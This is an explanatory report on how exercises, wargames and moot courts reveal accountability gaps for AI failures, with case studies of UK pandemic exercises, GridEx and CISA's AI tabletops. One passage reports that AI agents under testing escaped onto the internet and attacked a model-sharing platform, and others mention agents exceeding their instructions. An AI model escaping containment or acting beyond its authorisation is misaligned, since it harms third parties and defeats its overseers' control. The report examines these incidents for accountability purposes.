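# Tabletop exercises, wargames and moot courts as tests of who answers for AI failures

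## What an accountability gap is and how exercises look for one

Tabletop exercises, wargames and moot courts rehearse events that have not happened. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles say how they would respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. In a wargame, teams have opposing aims, and their moves shape what happens next. In a moot court, two sides argue the law of an invented dispute before a judge. Soldiers, emergency planners and law students have long practised this way, and governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and law schools now use these methods to prepare for AI failures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists tabletop exercises among the steps that could make an international crisis over AI less likely.

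Such a rehearsal can also show who would answer for the damage, and sometimes it shows that nobody would. An accountability gap is a harm for which at least one of five practical questions has no workable answer. The questions come from a definition of accountability that is older than the current AI industry.

### Five questions about any harm

"Accountability" is a loose word. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

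Under this definition, a company that publishes a safety report is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body is in place to question it. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences; otherwise it is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually makes recommendations and leaves parliament to apply the pressure.

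Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but researchers on AI have taken the definition over. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which a forum judges conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability also means "establishing facts and assigning causality". Put together, these give five questions to ask about any harm:

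1. Who had the duty to prevent it?
2. Who can demand an account?
3. What evidence will exist, and who holds it?
4. What can anyone prove?
5. Who pays or faces punishment?

Evidence and proof need separate questions because a complete record of events may still not show whose mistake caused the loss. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, but people who expect a forum to judge them later tend to change their behaviour beforehand. An exercise raises these questions early, while a firm can still rewrite a contract or start keeping a log.

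### Why AI makes them harder

Much of the current evidence comes from a closed-door session in London on 4 December 2025, part of the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. Thirty-six experts from 12 countries took part, including staff of AI companies and government AI institutes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) sets out the ideas that drew notable support there. Participants did not have to agree on them, so the document is best read as informed opinion about where things go wrong. It does not measure how often they do.

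Duties are hard to assign because an AI product passes through several firms. A developer builds the model, other companies may adapt it or build it into software, and a deployer puts it to use. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of telling who contributed what. One remedy is to treat the whole organisation as a single actor and leave it to deal with its own staff. This doesn't work along a supply chain, where no organisation has authority over all the others. The European Union's AI Act tries to fix duties by giving the provider's obligations to whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on it. But The Future Society reports that firms further down the chain often lack the technical skill to tell whether their changes count as substantial.

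Responsibility can also be unclear when an AI agent (software that uses a model to take actions without a person approving each one) does something nobody ordered or foresaw. This can happen because developers train a model on data rather than writing out its conduct rule by rule. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, credits a writer named Matthias with first raising this worry, under the name "responsibility gap". The gap may be narrower in law. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that the legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. They say deployers ought to know that such harm is possible, because there are already published cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They are promoting their own registration system, but they base this argument on established negligence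 cases. They also cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Unpredictable behaviour is probably less of an obstacle to establishing a duty than to proving a case.

A forum that wants an account needs the power to ask for it and the skill to understand the reply. According to The Future Society, government AI safety institutes have the technical staff but no enforcement power, and they see new models only because companies let them, while regulators can enforce but often lack the expertise. Legal power may not be enough to get a full account either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other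 Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the same filing, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had disclosed 27 publicly. These are California's allegations. OpenAI had published its own account of the attack in August and said it was isolating its tests more strictly.

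The evidence is split between companies. Developers know how a model behaves and deployers see what it does to people, but confidentiality clauses typically keep each from the other's data. The Future Society concludes that no firm can then trace whether a fault began in the original model, in its later training or in the way someone connected it to other software, and every firm can plausibly blame another. Investigators often cannot even establish which system was involved. On a smaller scale, a bank may see what a customer's AI shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

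Even with good records, proof would be difficult. An agent acts in many small steps, each depending on the context at that moment, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns that such decisions are hard to reproduce afterwards. Most legal systems require a claimant to show that a particular party was careless, but the harm may result from several firms' decisions, none of which was careless on its own. Legislators can ease the burden of proof with a presumption, a rule that courts treat something as proved unless the other side disproves it. For instance, the EU's revised product liability rules presume a defect when a defendant withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

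Finally, who pays depends heavily on contracts the parties signed before the failure. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared the terms of nine providers of AI coding tools and found that all nine make the user responsible for the output, while the caps on the provider's liability vary. Banks have begun to write similar terms. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that from 24 November 2026, customers of the American bank Wells Fargo who let outside AI agents into their accounts bear the cost of the agents' mistakes.

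### An invented case: the bank's agent

In this invented case, a British bank offers its customers an AI agent that moves their spare cash between savings products. The bank bought the agent from a software supplier, which built it on a model rented from a developer. One weekend the agent breaks thousands of fixed-term deposits and puts the money into a falling fund, and customers lose £9 million. The bank's contract with the supplier caps the supplier's liability at £1 million. The developer holds the logs, which record the model's inputs, outputs and version. The bank has no contract with the developer, and the developer's terms with the supplier do not require the developer to release anything.

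| | Bank (deployer) | Supplier | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the duty? | The bank, to its customers and under financial regulation | The supplier, to the bank, as far as the contract goes | Empty |
| Who can demand an account? | Customers, the regulator, the courts | The bank, under the contract | Empty |
| What evidence will exist, and who holds it? | Records of every transfer, held by the bank | The instructions and settings it gave the model, held by the supplier | The logs, held by the developer; no contract gives anyone else access |
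| What can anyone prove? | That the bank's agent moved the money and customers lost £9 million | Empty | Empty |
| Who pays or faces punishment? | The bank: up to £9 million to customers, and perhaps a fine | The supplier: at most £1 million to the bank | Empty |

Five of the fifteen cells stay empty. A harm needs a workable answer from somebody, but not from all three firms, so an empty cell is not necessarily an accountability gap. If the bank has to repay a customer, it matters little to the customer that the developer owes no duty. The row on proof is more serious, because the bank's records establish that the money went but nothing in the row establishes why. The supplier may have written bad instructions, or a new version of the model may have misread good ones, and nobody can tell which without the logs. A court might order the developer to produce them, but only if someone went to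 court and the logs still existed by then.

If the customers' claim succeeds, the bank pays them £9 million and recovers at most £1 million from the supplier, leaving it with a loss of at least £8 million. If the bank cannot show that the supplier broke the contract, it recovers nothing and bears the whole loss. Terms like those at Wells Fargo would shift the loss towards the customers, but those terms cover agents that customers bring in from outside, and a regulator might not let a bank do the same with its own agent. In each case the developer pays nothing, so the accountability gap remains even if customers get all their money back. The developer has little reason to look for a fault in its model, and the next bank to use that model runs the same risk.

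The bank's column is full largely because of financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, set out in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) what it expects of firms and technology providers that develop or deploy such agents. Obligations stay with the regulated business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). At the start of the year, it was less clear how much assurance a senior manager must have had. In January, Members of Parliament asked the FCA for practical guidance on this by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Some of the empty cells could also fill, because technology companies may themselves come under financial regulation once their products can arrange loans, payments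 or investments for consumers, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports.

### How the exercises run

The bank could draw up that table without an exercise if it knew what to put in it. Usually it does not, because the answers depend on other people's contracts, habits and assumptions, which an exercise can help uncover.

The planners of a tabletop exercise first decide what they want to learn and write a scenario to fit. They invite people who would handle the real event and give them roles, often their own jobs. A facilitator describes the opening situation, for example that customers are reporting on a Saturday morning that their deposits have gone. The players say what they would do, whom they would ring and on what authority. Every so often the facilitator gives them an inject, which is a new piece of information. For example, the supplier's engineer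 blames the model, and an hour later the developer replies that its logs are confidential. Afterwards the players discuss what went badly, and the organisers write an after-action report on what they found and what should change.

A tabletop exercise is well suited to testing who has which duties and who can demand an account. It can reveal, for example, that two managers each thought the other could switch an agent off. It can also reveal missing evidence, because someone at the table has to say whether a bank can get the logs and under which clause. It cannot test what anyone could prove, because the scenario's author has either decided what caused the loss or left it open. The Future Society urges regulators to convene exercises. It notes that they are compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear power, whereas many organisations have AI response plans that they have never tried. In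 *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which AI security work would be most cost-effective, and response playbooks suited to AI supply chains came third.

A wargame adds opposition by dividing the players into teams, each with its own aims, resources and private information. In every turn the teams study the situation, confer and choose their moves. Rules, dice or a referee then determine the outcome, a step called adjudication, and the next turn starts from there. After the last turn the players explain their choices. In a wargame of the bank's weekend, the bank would want to find the cause quickly, the supplier to stay under its cap, and the developer to protect its trade secrets and its other customers. The developer's team could hand over the logs, offer a summary, or wait until its normal deletion date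 has passed.

A player in a tabletop exercise can promise to cooperate without losing anything. In a wargame, cooperating may lose the game, so wargames are better at testing whether an actor would answer a demand and whether evidence would survive when the actor benefits from staying silent. Real organisations face similar pressures, and *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists organisational incentives against transparency among the main barriers to AI accountability. A wargame can also test attribution, the work of establishing who or what caused an incident, if the organisers hide the cause from the players. However, what happens next depends on the adjudication, and therefore on what the referee or rule-writers believe about the world.

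A moot court starts from a case file that sets out the agreed facts and the points in dispute. Two teams represent the claimant and the defendant. They usually file written arguments, then speak before a judge or panel who interrupt with questions. The judges give a decision, often with reasons. The bank's case would make a reasonable moot, since the teams could argue over whether the cap holds if the supplier knew of the fault and whether the developer owed the customers any duty. A moot tests whether the law contains a duty and who would have to pay. Because both sides accept the facts, it hardly tests whether anyone could have established them.

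A mock trial partly addresses that limitation. Each side calls witnesses, produces documents and challenges the other's evidence, and judges or jurors decide what happened as well as how the law applies. The bank's expert would have to explain the agent's behaviour to twelve jurors without the logs, which is a fair test of what the bank can prove. But a single verdict may reflect one persuasive speaker. To find out what changes verdicts, researchers instead use mock juror experiments, in which they randomly assign many people different versions of the same case, for example with and without the logs, and compare whom they hold liable.

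The three forms also leave different records. A moot may produce a reasoned judgment, a wargame a history of moves and the players' reasons for them, and a tabletop a list of recommendations, ideally with a name and a date beside each. The organisation that ran the exercise normally holds that list. Whether outsiders can see it, and later ask what became of the recommendations, again depends on who can demand an account.

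## Britain's pandemic exercises: Cygnus in 2016 and Pegasus in 2025

Britain's pandemic exercises are the easiest place to see what happens to an exercise's recommendations. They had nothing to do with AI, but two of them took place less than four years before Covid-19 reached the country, and a public inquiry later compelled the government to hand over its papers. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, traced what officials did with the lessons before the pandemic. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, can require ministers and officials to testify under oath, and her team identified more than 18,000 relevant documents for this first stage.

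### An influenza exercise and a coronavirus exercise

Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016. It was a command post exercise, which is similar to a tabletop exercise. The leaders of each organisation play their own roles from the places where they would work in a real emergency. Front-line staff do not take part, so the method is better at testing whether information travels between organisations than whether a hospital could cope. More than 950 people took part in Cygnus, from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the devolved nations, the health service, Public Health England (then the national public health agency), six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies.

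The Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Players worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the centre from which the government manages national crises. Because the exercise started so late in the outbreak, they could not practise stopping the virus in its first weeks.

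The exercise produced four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. The first conclusion, according to the UK government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*, was that developing a "concept of operations" for a pandemic would help to manage a response across many departments and agencies. Britain lacked such an overview of how the parts of a pandemic response fit together and who coordinates them. Another conclusion from Cygnus was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

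Players in the 2016 exercise relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. Organisations had planned without talking to one another. The health service proposed to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care facilities, and the exercise showed how much support this would require from a care system with little spare capacity. An earlier part of Cygnus, held in Wales in 2014, had identified the capacity of adult social care as the most serious weakness.

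Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016, eight months before the main Cygnus exercise. It concerned MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, which had broken out in South Korea the year before. The scenario started with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants wanted to know how South Korea, which quarantined about 17,000 people, had managed its outbreak. They discussed whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, what legal right the state had to restrict people's movement, and whether hotels could house people in isolation. They ended with 12 actions, which included developing a diagnostic test with a plan for scaling it up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

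### What happened to the lessons

The Department of Health had commissioned Alice, so it was responsible for assigning each action to someone, but it assigned none of them. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of the actions, but nobody completed the paper on South Korea or the plan on quarantine. A briefing paper costs very little, so tight budgets can hardly explain why the South Korea paper was not completed. Because nobody had been assigned to write it, no particular official had failed to do so. In a September 2020 review, the department acknowledged that understanding Asian countries' responses better might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

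Cygnus had more formal follow-up, at least at first. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) opens by suggesting that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons and assess whether to do anything more, without naming them or setting a date. Ministers had been more definite in February 2017, when a sub-committee of the National Security Council, which brings together ministers responsible for security, asked for a programme of work. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health, took charge of it in March.

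Even so, Hallett found that nobody at the February meeting mentioned the central conclusion of Cygnus, that the country's plans were not good enough. Ministers did discuss keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic and using more radical measures to control transmission, but the board left all three out of its work plan. The ministerial sub-committee never met again. The board had intended to finish by early 2018, but that April ministers set out another 12 months of work, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

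Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources. Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary the following summer, told the Inquiry that he had found the board reassuring because "there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Ministers who ask about a lesson and are told that a board is responsible for it may not check when the board last met.

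In June 2020, officials recorded what the government had done about each of the 22 lessons, in a document the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. They counted eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. The document lists the Civil Contingencies Secretariat as the owner of the lesson on the concept of operations, but the government could move the Secretariat's staff to other work. The officials also noted that the lessons did not match the 2017 work programme one for one, so the board could in principle finish a project and still leave a lesson open.

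Witnesses attributed the delay mainly to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Secretariat paused all but a few essential activities. According to a summary by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, one health department official said in evidence that a no-deal exit was a very real and credible threat at the time. This is a reasonable defence, since no government can prepare for everything at once. Two ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, also argued that Yellowhammer had left the country better prepared for Covid. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and witnesses also described larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains.

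Hallett recorded those benefits but did not accept that Yellowhammer explained the failure. The programme had missed its first deadline before the no-deal work reached its height, and she concluded that the board would not have finished on time in any case. The Cabinet Office had also repeatedly set work aside to deal with emergencies, at least 32 of them since 2009. The Welsh readiness board appears to have delayed its own work until its UK counterpart had updated the 2011 national influenza strategy, an update the UK board never completed. In Scotland, eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete when Covid arrived.

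### Who could have asked

Outside pressure might have kept the work going, but those with the most reason to apply it did not know what Cygnus had found. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part. The report's distribution list included all 42, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only in 2020, after another body had gone to court. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers could not learn from the findings either, although care homes would have had to take in patients moved out of hospitals. Hancock (2020) published the report in October 2020, four years after the exercise.

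Alice remained out of public view for even longer. The Local Government Association first heard of it in autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Mark Lloyd, the association's chief executive, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed how councils planned.

Lord Bethell defended Cygnus for the government in the House of Lords in June 2020. He said that the whole point of such an exercise is to find weaknesses, and that improvements made afterwards had helped with Covid (Parallel Parliament, 2020). He was right about the purpose, and a government that expects to be embarrassed by every weakness an exercise finds will probably commission easier ones. But his argument is a better defence of holding the three-day exercise in October 2016 than of what the government did over the next three years.

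The other defence is that Cygnus was about influenza. The UK government explains in its annex that the exercise "was not designed to consider other potential pandemics", or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. This explains why the lessons include no plan for mass testing or lockdowns. It doesn't excuse inaction on lessons that would apply to any severe pandemic, such as the shortage of care capacity or the missing overview of who coordinates. Alice did concern a coronavirus, but its planners had a large outbreak in mind, not a pandemic. Hallett regarded the narrow scope as a fault in itself. No exercise in any of the four nations had tested a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, and nobody in the department or at Public Health England had considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a pandemic down.

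Cygnus and Alice found real gaps, but nobody had to answer for closing them. Of the five questions about any harm, the one about evidence has the best answer here. Officials recorded the lessons and, later, how many they had completed. The duty to act was weaker, because it lay with boards and units, and no rule required a board to keep meeting. The weakest answer is to the question of who could demand an account. The ministers' sub-committee was the natural body to do so until it stopped meeting, and councils and care homes could not press anyone about findings they had never seen. Proof is also difficult. Hallett concluded that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises, but that is a judgement about the whole system. It would be very hard to show how much harm came from one unwritten briefing paper, and so to hold anyone liable for it.

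### A deadline for reports and action plans

Participants in Exercise Shipshape, which rehearsed a SARS outbreak in June 2003, had already raised problems with contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes, as well as the unclear roles of government departments. Many of these problems came up repeatedly until 2016, so more exercises would not have solved them. Hallett concluded that exercises and their reports had become an end in themselves, and that the reports did not help anyone hold agencies or political leaders to account.

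Hallett still thought exercises worthwhile. Her Recommendation 6 is that the four governments of the UK hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. It should cover every stage, from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years, and consider how to help vulnerable people. The requirement on vulnerable people responds to the work of two experts on health inequality, who found no mention of such people's needs in the papers of 12 earlier exercises. Hallett also wanted a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the planning of each exercise, partly so that somebody would ask the "what if" questions that officials had not asked about Alice and Cygnus.

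Under Recommendation 7, each government should publish a report of the findings, lessons and recommendations within three months of the end of every civil emergency exercise. Within six months, it should publish an action plan that sets out the specific steps it will take and which body will take each one. Governments may withhold material for national security reasons. Reports and plans should also go into a single archive that everyone involved in emergency planning can use.

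If this rule had applied to Cygnus, which ended in October 2016, a public report would have appeared by January 2017 and a plan naming the body responsible for each step by April. Councils and care homes could then have asked those bodies what they had done. The rule relies on publicity because it sets no penalty for a missed deadline. It also does not define when an exercise concludes.

### Pegasus and the question of when an exercise ends

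The first big test was Exercise Pegasus, which the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes as the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. It involved all four nations and thousands of participants. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the core days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, and covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic. The fictional pandemic was caused by a new enterovirus from an invented island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

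Pegasus corrected two of the faults in Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and making players deal with the early stages, when containment might still work. The exercise came 14 months after Hallett's report, well within the three years set in recommendation 6. The Scottish Government (2026) listed taking part in Pegasus as its action on that recommendation.

Publication has been slower. The planners scheduled a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026. In January 2026 Baroness Anderson, speaking for the government in the Lords, said that this phase would take place that summer and that a report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, promised the full report in winter 2026. There was no sign of the report by 5 December 2026, and it is unclear whether the recovery phase went ahead as planned.

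Whether the government has broken Hallett's rule depends on when the three months start. In a written answer of 9 December 2025 (*Disease Control*, Dalton 2025), health minister Ashley Dalton told Parliament that live participation had ended but a fourth phase was still to come, and that a single report would cover all the phases after a detailed evaluation. On the government's view, then, the exercise had not yet concluded and the three months had not begun. The three months could also run from 5 November 2025, which Dalton had given in an earlier answer as the end of live participation.

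| If Pegasus concluded on | Report due by | Action plan due by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025, the last core day | 30 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| 5 November 2025, the end of live participation | 5 February 2026 | 5 May 2026 |
| 31 August 2026, if the recovery phase took up the whole summer | 30 November 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

The government's reading has some merit. Hallett asked for an exercise that covered every stage of a pandemic, and recovery is arguably one of them. A report on the first three phases would have been incomplete, and evaluating the responses of thousands of people takes time. If the recovery phase was delayed until the autumn, the report might not be due until early 2027. It is also hardly late by the government's own timetable, since winter has only just begun.

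But the government had usable findings well before then. The strategy of March 2026 draws on early results from Pegasus, so officials knew enough four months after the last core day to base national policy on them. They could have published those results as an interim report and added the recovery phase later, which recommendation 7 does not prevent. Meanwhile, councils and care homes again have to plan without the full findings of an exercise meant to help them. Also, if the rule's three months start only when the last phase ends, the organisation that owes the report can delay its deadline by scheduling another phase. Counting from the last day of live play, or from the end of each phase, would prevent this.

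Under the strategy, the UK Health Security Agency, which took over much of Public Health England's work, is to build new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, ten years after Alice called for a test that could be scaled up. It is less clear who will coordinate the response. In the strategy's section on implementation, the UK government states that the document is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out roles and responsibilities for the response. These may appear in a separate Pandemic Response Plan. Before Pegasus, Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that work on this plan was under way. Until such a plan is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has closed the first gap that Cygnus found.

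The Inquiry can press governments on all this only by writing to them. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, an institution should publish its response to a recommendation within six months. If it does not, the Inquiry sends a series of letters, announces the later ones, and finally asks the institution for its reasons and publishes the answer. The Inquiry sends these letters only when an institution has not responded, so one that accepted the three-month rule and then missed the deadline would not receive them.

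After that, the governments are due to report progress every May and November, starting in November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard for these updates, and officials redesigned the dashboard for the first one. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK tracks progress separately because it does not want to rely on the government's account. In September 2026, its *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026) rated 11 of the Inquiry's first 36 recommendations as on track, 13 as having made moderate progress and six as having made little. The government had rejected the other six. The group plans to keep the tracker going for years because, by its count, governments fully implemented only one in five of the recommendations from about 30 earlier inquiries into healthcare scandals.

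## Cyber exercises and the 2024 American tabletops on AI incidents

Since 2011, North American electricity companies have rehearsed an attack on the power grid every two years in an exercise called GridEx. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid, runs GridEx through the E-ISAC, its centre for collecting warnings from utilities and passing them on. The eighth edition ended on 20 November 2025, three weeks after the last core day of Pegasus. NERC released its public report on 2 March 2026, according to APPA (2026), the association of publicly owned American utilities. That was ten days later than Hallett's three-month rule would have allowed, but well before the report on Pegasus.

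### How GridEx works

The exercise has two parts. In the first, held on 18 and 19 November in 2025, organisations across the continent use their own emergency plans to respond at the same time to simulated cyber and physical attacks. The second is an invitation-only tabletop where industry and government executives discuss the policy questions the attacks raise. The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). More than 370 organisations took part, a 48 percent increase on 2023 (APPA, 2025). The growth is partly a recovery, since the 2019 exercise drew more than 500.

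Players practise reporting incidents as well as responding to them. During the 2017 edition, they sent the E-ISAC 204 notices about cyber events and 364 about physical ones. They also filed 244 of the emergency forms that utilities must send the US Department of Energy after a real disturbance. Such counts let organisers compare what players reported with what they should have reported in the scenario, which is harder when people only describe what they would do.

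Smaller utilities can now use "GridEx-in-a-Box", a cut-down version of GridEx, and choose only the ready-made injects that fit their systems (Graham, 2025, *GridEx VIII*). This makes an exercise feasible for a utility with few staff, but a utility that picks its own injects can also avoid testing its weak points.

Utilities have a legal reason to take part in GridEx. Graham, who is responsible for security at an electricity cooperative in North Dakota, notes that the NERC standard CIP-008 requires them to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 months, and that GridEx can count as the test. Under the same standard, a utility has 90 days after a test to write down the lessons, change its plan and inform everyone with a role in it. NERC can fine a utility that does not. Unlike the actions from Exercise Alice, these lessons come with a deadline and someone responsible for them.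 But the standard covers only the utility's own plan, and nobody has to carry out the recommendations that GridEx reports make to governments or the industry as a whole.

### What became of the recommendations

Emergency communication has come up repeatedly. The preliminary findings from 2017 listed the resilience of communications, specifically between utilities and reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a whole region. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* describes how, after the 2023 edition, the executives recommended finding ways to keep voice and data connections working and improving coordination between industry and federal governments. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told reporters that "we have no use if we don't put them into practice". The E-ISAC was preparing an action plan, and several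 companies had started on some of the recommendations.

Two years later, after the 2025 exercise, NERC returned to the subject of communication. It recommended that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council communicate better with each other so that they can still coordinate in a large emergency. Utility chief executives deal with the government through the council. The earlier finding concerned communication between utilities and their coordinators, and GridEx scenarios are meant to overload the players, so the new recommendation doesn't show that nobody had acted since 2017. Still, eight years of findings on communication suggest that the industry has improved parts of the system without settling who must be able to reach whom when the telephones fail.

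A recommendation about the exercise itself fared much better. The 2023 edition led to calls for more Canadian participants and for formats that suit a wider range of organisations. By the next edition, the E-ISAC had introduced the boxed version and a separate tabletop kit. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70 percent, and more Canadian organisations joined. The E-ISAC designs GridEx, so it could make these changes alone, whereas better emergency communication needs hundreds of companies and two federal governments to act.

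NERC's *GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014) called for ways to preserve evidence and collect forensic data. Engineers who want the power back on have good reason to wipe a computer and restart it, which may destroy the traces needed to prove what happened in an attack. Another NERC standard, CIP-009, now requires utilities to have a process for preserving data on the cause of a serious cyber incident, as long as this doesn't delay recovery. The exercise can't have prompted this requirement, because federal regulators approved the standard only days after the exercise ended. By contrast, the developer in the case of the bank's agent could delete its logs on schedule.

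### Emergency orders and the cost of obeying them

In a severe attack, the President can declare a grid security emergency under a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act. The Secretary of Energy can then order utilities to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. This makes clear who decides, but a utility still has to worry about the cost of obeying and the laws it might break by doing so.

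Federal energy regulators must create a way for a company to recover substantial and prudent spending that it could not recover through its normal rates or market prices. The executives at the 2023 tabletop recommended better arrangements for operating during prolonged disruptions to energy markets. Such a disruption would also make cost recovery harder, because without a working market there is no obvious price for paying a power station that ran under orders.

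The law also protects a company that breaks a reliability rule or an environmental limit because an order required it to. Congress had in mind a 2005 case in which the Department of Energy ordered a coal plant in Virginia to keep running, and the state later fined its operator for the resulting air pollution. But the law does not expressly stop customers from suing over losses they suffered when a utility cut off supply as ordered.

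A separate and older power shows who pays in practice. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy direct the temporary operation of the electricity system in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* traces it back to 1935. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used it to stop a Michigan utility from retiring its J.H. Campbell power plant. Regulators then let the utility recover the cost from customers across much of the Midwest, who had no part in the decision. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that such presidential control over the grid will be expensive for consumers.

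After the 2025 exercise, NERC also recommended that governments and industry identify technology that companies can legally use against drones, and clarify what help the government could give. Under American law, only public authorities may use most methods of bringing down a drone. A utility that jams a drone over its own substation to prevent a blackout may therefore commit an offence.

### Two tabletops on AI incidents

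The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber agency, began running this kind of exercise for AI in 2024. It did so through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The first AI tabletop, on 13 June 2024, involved more than 50 AI experts, according to Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). They worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI and discussed how to share information during the response.

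For the second tabletop, CISA added critical infrastructure operators that were putting AI into their own operations, so deployers took part alongside AI companies. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what information each side could usefully share, how companies would respond to an AI incident that developed in several stages, and where industry and government plans fell short. CISA also offers the scenarios for others to use.

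Those objectives concern the third of the five questions about any harm, which is about evidence, and to a lesser extent the second. A company that tells CISA about an attack helps others defend themselves and creates a record that someone may later want to see. The organisers did not try to establish who would be liable or who would pay. This was sensible if they wanted company staff to speak freely, since few lawyers would let a client discuss its liability in front of its regulators and competitors.

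Unlike the British pandemic exercises, the second tabletop tested a draft remedy. CISA was turning the lessons into a playbook and had the players try out a draft. Officials could find faults in the playbook before publishing it, but they could not learn from a tabletop whether companies would follow it in a real incident.

### What the playbook leaves to choice

CISA had planned an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", and published it in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. Its checklists cover what a company might report, such as how it noticed the incident, which models or data the attacker affected, and how it has responded. The sender can attach a standard label that specifies who may see the material, ranging from named individuals to the general public. CISA can then analyse the report and warn others.

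The playbook is voluntary and creates no new duty to report and no penalty for not reporting. A developer can decide that an incident is not worth reporting, or leave out the most useful part, and CISA cannot use the playbook to demand more. The playbook also concerns cybersecurity, so it suits an attack on an AI system better than a mistake the system makes by itself. If the bank's agent moved customers' money because it had misread its instructions, with no intruder involved, the checklists would barely apply.

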